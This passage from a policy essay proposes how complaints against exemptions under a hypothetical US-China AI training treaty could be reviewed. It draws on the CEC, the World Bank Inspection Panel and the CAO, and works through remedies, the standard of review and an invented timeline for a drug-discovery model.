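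Factual records can help even though they are not binding. The success stories on the CEC's *Submissions on Enforcement Matters* page include a water treatment plant at a polluted mine in British Columbia and the clean-up of an abandoned lead smelter in Mexico. The CEC chose these examples itself, and local campaigners deserve some of the credit. The smelter clean-up finished in 2009, years after the record. It was still well worth doing because lead slag stays where it is until someone removes it, but a trained AI model can be copied during a delay like that.

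### The World Bank's Inspection Panel

The World Bank created its Inspection Panel in 1993 to hear complaints from people who believe the Bank has harmed them by breaking its own policies. After the Panel registers a complaint, the Bank's management has 21 days to respond, and the Panel then has another 21 to recommend whether to investigate, according to Devex's *What you need to know about the World Bank's Inspection Panel*. The Bank's Board, which represents member governments, must authorise any investigation. The Board rejected several recommendations in the 1990s, but in 1999 it agreed not to judge the merits of a complaint at this stage. Since then, affected people have been able to trigger an investigation by persuading the Panel.

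The Inspection Panel's statistics page, *Cases Receipt*, lists 192 complaints, of which the Panel registered 133 and investigated 43. An investigation produces findings, not orders. The same management that made the mistake then proposes an action plan to remedy it. The Board approves the plan, and management reports on its progress twice a year.

This can take years. The Panel registered a complaint about a coastal project in Togo in September 2021, and the Board approved an action plan two years later. The World Bank Group task force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) says management was still carrying out that plan in March 2026. In July 2023, the Panel registered a complaint about a tourism and conservation project in Tanzania, and the Board approved a plan in April 2025. In Bolivia, the Panel found that management's failures had led to harm from a road project, but the affected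 communities say they have had no redress, according to the campaign group Bank Information Center's *The World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability*.

The Bank has changed the Panel's mandate several times. In 2020 it added a service through which complainants can negotiate with the borrowing government, and let the Panel check, for some action plans, whether management had carried them out. In 2025 it made the Panel and the negotiation service separate bodies. In June 2026 it decided to merge both with the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), the watchdog for its private-sector lending. The World Bank (2026) promised that the merger would not weaken existing protections. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) reported that NGOs still doubted the new body's independence and that nobody had yet written its rules.

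### A finding that the Board rejected

Later that month, the same governments rejected one of the CAO's findings. The case began with a 2022 complaint about six Cambodian microfinance lenders that had received investment from the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's private-sector arm. The CAO found that the IFC had broken its environmental and social policies in choosing and overseeing these investments, and that borrowers had suffered as a result. According to ICIJ (2026), IFC management replied that the policies did not apply to microfinance and that the CAO therefore had no authority to investigate.

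The Board agreed with management. It said there had been no breach of policy but approved a "Special Management Action Plan" to help the 18 complainants, for example by restructuring their loans (IFC, 2026). According to CAO (2026), the Board then told the watchdog to suspend its other cases on consumer protection in microfinance and accept no new ones.

The Board had some right to interpret policies it had approved, but it could have settled the question much earlier. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *International Finance Corporation needs extra time to review* (2023) reported that in July 2023 the Board was considering whether to uphold or overturn the CAO's decision to investigate. The investigation went ahead, and the Board ruled the subject out only after the finding had gone against the IFC.

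In TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026), two advocates for complainants call this decision unprecedented and report that the head of the CAO resigned over it. They also say that the Board approved a hydroelectric project in Bhutan on terms that denied affected communities access to the CAO.

The Executive Council of an AI treaty could do much the same. After a finding against the drug-discovery model, it could declare that "medical technology" covers any model a drug company trains, or that complainants may not contest medical exemptions. The treaty should therefore let the Council change the exemption test only for future applications, and bar it from placing individual projects beyond review.

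### Who should decide

It would be better for somebody else to decide any complaint that the exemption body disputes. The exemption body knows the file and could answer quickly, but the European Commission's long run of refusals on internal review is a discouraging precedent for letting a body decide complaints about its own decisions. The exemption body could still correct an obvious mistake while the screener is reading the complaint.

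The Executive Council would be a worse choice. It could leave complaints unanswered, as the CEC's Council does, and its consensus rule would make this even easier. Two of the three governments on the CEC's Council can overrule the third, but on an AI council of two, either government could block a decision.

The remaining option is a separate panel. Three members could hear each case, drawn from a standing list of perhaps twelve people who do not work for governments, the exemption body or AI developers. Two should have trained or tested large models themselves, and the third should be a lawyer. For an American project, the panel might consist of an American, a Chinese member and someone from a third country. The third-country member would often have the deciding vote. The US government would dislike letting a Chinese expert read the file, but the draft treaty already lets inspectors from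 both countries into the data centre.

### How closely to re-examine the decision

A panel could check only whether the exemption body followed the right steps and gave reasons. It could go further and look for a clear error, as EU judges do, or decide for itself whether the applicant has met the exemption test. This choice, which lawyers call the standard of review, can determine the outcome.

Suppose the test requires 95 percent confidence that a model will stay narrow. The exemption body was 97 percent confident that the drug-discovery model would, but the panel, after reading the same evidence, is only 80 percent confident. If the panel checks only the procedure, the exemption stands. If the panel looks for a clear error, it probably still stands, because a reasonable official could have arrived at 97 percent. The panel would find that the applicant failed the test only if it decided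 the question for itself.

One reason for the panel to defer to the exemption body is that the body has more staff and has seen more applications, so the panel may be wrong when they disagree. This is a better argument than the usual one, that the original decision-maker knows the subject better than the reviewer, which is often true when the reviewer is a judge but much less so when it is a panel with two engineers. A firm loses time and money on a sound project if the panel withdraws an exemption by mistake, but a mistake by the exemption body could result in a dangerous model, so a moratorium should accept some mistaken withdrawals.

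The panel should, though, decide afresh only the points that a complainant has put in serious doubt. If it repeated the whole assessment, it would duplicate the exemption body's work and build up a longer queue of cases. It should also consider evidence that has appeared since the exemption. By the time of a review, the panel can test a partly trained model, and the results will usually be more informative than the forecast in the application.

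### The complainant's role in the review

A complainant treated as a party to the case can normally see the evidence, answer the other side and perhaps appeal, while one treated as a source supplies information and waits for the result. In the CEC's process, governments may comment on a draft factual record, but the complainant has no such right. The Aarhus committee sends its draft to both sides.

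An NGO or a group of researchers should have a role between these two. They should receive the public parts of the panel's draft finding and have a few days to correct mistakes. The public advocate, who can read the closed file, would argue their points about the secret evidence. The rival laboratory should remain only a source and wait for the published finding, because even a redacted draft might help it copy a competitor.

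### Should the finding bind?

A panel's finding could bind everyone as soon as the panel publishes it, or it could be advice that the governments are free to ignore. It could also take effect after a short delay unless the Council votes it down. Since the Council acts by consensus, both the United States and China would have to vote against the finding to block it.

Because each Council member can already veto an exemption, these rules produce different results mainly when governments would rather not act.

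| Who wants to keep the exemption | Binding panel | Advisory panel | Finding stands unless voted down |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two governments | It ends | It ends only if the other government uses its veto | It ends |
| Both governments | It ends, if they obey | It continues, despite the published criticism | It continues, if both vote openly to keep it |
| Neither government | It ends | It ends once either uses its veto | It ends |

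Suppose Washington wants to keep the exemption for the drug-discovery model and Beijing has no strong view. If the finding is only advice, Beijing might keep quiet in return for American silence about a Chinese project, and nobody could prove that the two had made a deal. If the finding stands unless voted down, keeping quiet would end the exemption. The two governments might still make that deal, but Beijing would have to vote publicly for an American project that independent experts had just found unsafe.

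Since 1995, a World Trade Organization ruling has taken effect unless every member, including the winning side, agrees to reject it, which has never happened in a contested case. The United States eventually resisted by blocking the appointment of appeal judges until the appeals body stopped working in December 2019. Members of an AI panel should therefore stay in office until somebody replaces them.

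China could use this rule to keep a mistaken finding alive just to hurt an American firm, but the veto in the draft treaty already lets it hurt the firm without any finding. The more serious weakness is that the rule does little when both governments want the same dangerous project. Only a binding panel that the governments obeyed would protect the public then. They seem unlikely to accept such a panel at the start, and an order against either government could lead it to leave the treaty. Letting findings stand unless voted down is probably the strongest rule that both might sign.

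### Remedies

Once a finding takes effect, the remedy should depend on what is wrong and how far training has gone.

| Remedy | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New conditions, such as weekly tests | The project is sound but the monitoring is weak | Somebody has to enforce them |
| Narrower scope, such as removing computer code from the data | One part of the project causes the doubt | The model keeps what it has already learned |
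| Withdrawal of the exemption | The applicant has not shown that the model is narrow | The partly trained model still exists |
| Custody, with the technical body holding every copy | The model is risky but may have safe uses | The technical body becomes a target for thieves |
| Deletion | No safe use justifies keeping the model | Nobody can be sure that every copy is gone |

If the panel removes code from the data halfway through training, the firm may have to restart from an early saved copy or from the beginning. Custody could let the firm's chemists keep using the model to generate molecules through a controlled connection, without being able to copy it or train it further.

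Deletion has a precedent. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models that it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. But deletion is hard to verify, because a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes up roughly 700 gigabytes and a copy fits on one hard drive. Even if every copy were deleted, the developers would still remember how they trained the model.

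A late finding leaves only the weaker remedies. Suppose the drug-discovery run takes 90 days at a steady pace and passes the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP on day 30. If a tenth of the computation goes to code, the model has had 10^22 FLOP of training on code by day 3. After day 30, the panel can only reduce how far the model exceeds the limit.

The existing procedures would be far too slow for this. The CEC's secretariat took more than nine months to recommend a factual record on sewage in Tijuana, and when it did so in November 2026, the governments still had to vote. A finding after the run could still prevent the model's release or an extension of the exemption, but the firm might have copied the model by then.

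A rule for AI exemptions might read:

> A panel of three people who took no part in granting the exemption must decide within 25 days of the last admitted complaint about it. On each disputed point, the panel must decide for itself whether the applicant has shown that the project meets the exemption test, and must consider evidence that has emerged since the exemption. The panel may add conditions, narrow or withdraw the exemption, take custody of the model or order its deletion. It must publish its finding, apart from confidential passages. The finding takes effect ten days later unless every member of the Executive Council votes to set it aside and the Council publishes its reasons. The Council may not change the test for an existing exemption or exclude a project from review.

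### The drug-discovery case from start to finish

This invented calendar applies the suggested rules to the drug-discovery exemption. It assumes that 1 March is a Monday, that training takes 90 days, and that training continues during a review. Whether to allow training during a review is a separate choice.

| Date | What happens | Training so far (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The exemption body publishes the application | None |
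| 26 March | The rival laboratory objects, swearing that its own model did the same job with a tenth of the computation and no code | None |
| 2 April | The screener admits the objection | None |
| 9 April | The exemption body sends the rival a reasoned answer, and the panel finds no real doubt | None |
| 12 April | The exemption and its register entry take effect, and training starts | 0 |
| 3 May | The NGO requests a review | 0.7×10^24 |
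| 10 May | The screener admits the NGO's complaint | 0.9×10^24 |
| 11 May | Two researchers from different universities request a review | Just under 10^24 |
| 12 May | The period for complaints ends | 10^24, the treaty's limit |
| 18 May | The screener admits the researchers' complaint, and the panel groups it with the NGO's | 1.2×10^24 |
| 31 May | The panel finishes examining the data and testing the partly trained model | 1.6×10^24 |
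| 2 June | The panel questions the rival's engineers | 1.7×10^24 |
| 4 June | The panel sends out its draft finding | 1.8×10^24 |
| 9 June | The period for comments on the draft ends | 1.9×10^24 |
| 11 June | The panel publishes its finding | 2×10^24 |
| 21 June | The Council has not voted the finding down, so it takes effect | 2.3×10^24 |

The rival laboratory has to disclose facts that weaken its case, so it admits that its own model is poor at predicting how large molecules behave. The applicant replies that the additional computation will fix this problem and that the code is meant to help with chemical simulations. The panel reasonably accepts this in April, so the objection fails, but the rival's sworn evidence stays on file.

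The NGO cites the share of computer code in the register entry and the firm's hiring of people to write programming exercises. It names its funders, none of which competes with the firm.

The researchers train two small models on data like the firm's, one with code and one without. Both predict molecules equally well, but the one trained with code also learns to write simple programs. This is evidence against the firm's reason for including code, though small experiments can mislead. The exemption body does not tell the firm the researchers' names.

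The panel finds that about a third of the code is simulation scripts and the rest is ordinary software. In tests, the partly trained model fixes faulty programs unrelated to chemistry. Nobody broke a rule, because the firm had believed its own description, but it can no longer show that the model is narrow. The rival's engineers confirm that their own model never needed general software. The researchers correct the draft's account of their experiment, and the public advocate checks the closed passages.

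The panel withdraws the exemption, places every copy of the model in custody and invites the firm to apply again without the ordinary software. Stopping the run without taking custody would not have been enough, because the model has already had more than twice the computation the treaty allows. By DeepSeek's own figures for V3, the wasted computing would cost a little over $4 million.

A binding panel decision would have ended the exemption on 11 June, ten days sooner than it did end. If the panel could only advise, training would have finished on 11 July unless the United States or China had used its veto. The panel might never have seen the data if it had needed the Council's permission to investigate, as the CEC's secretariat does.

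The outcome also depends heavily on how fast the firm trains. By Scher and colleagues' figures, about 400 H100 chips would finish the run in 90 days, but 4,000 would finish it in nine, before the NGO had complained. The exemption should therefore cap daily computation. Spreading the run over seven months would keep the model below 10^24 FLOP until 21 June, but it would delay a sound drug-discovery project by four months.
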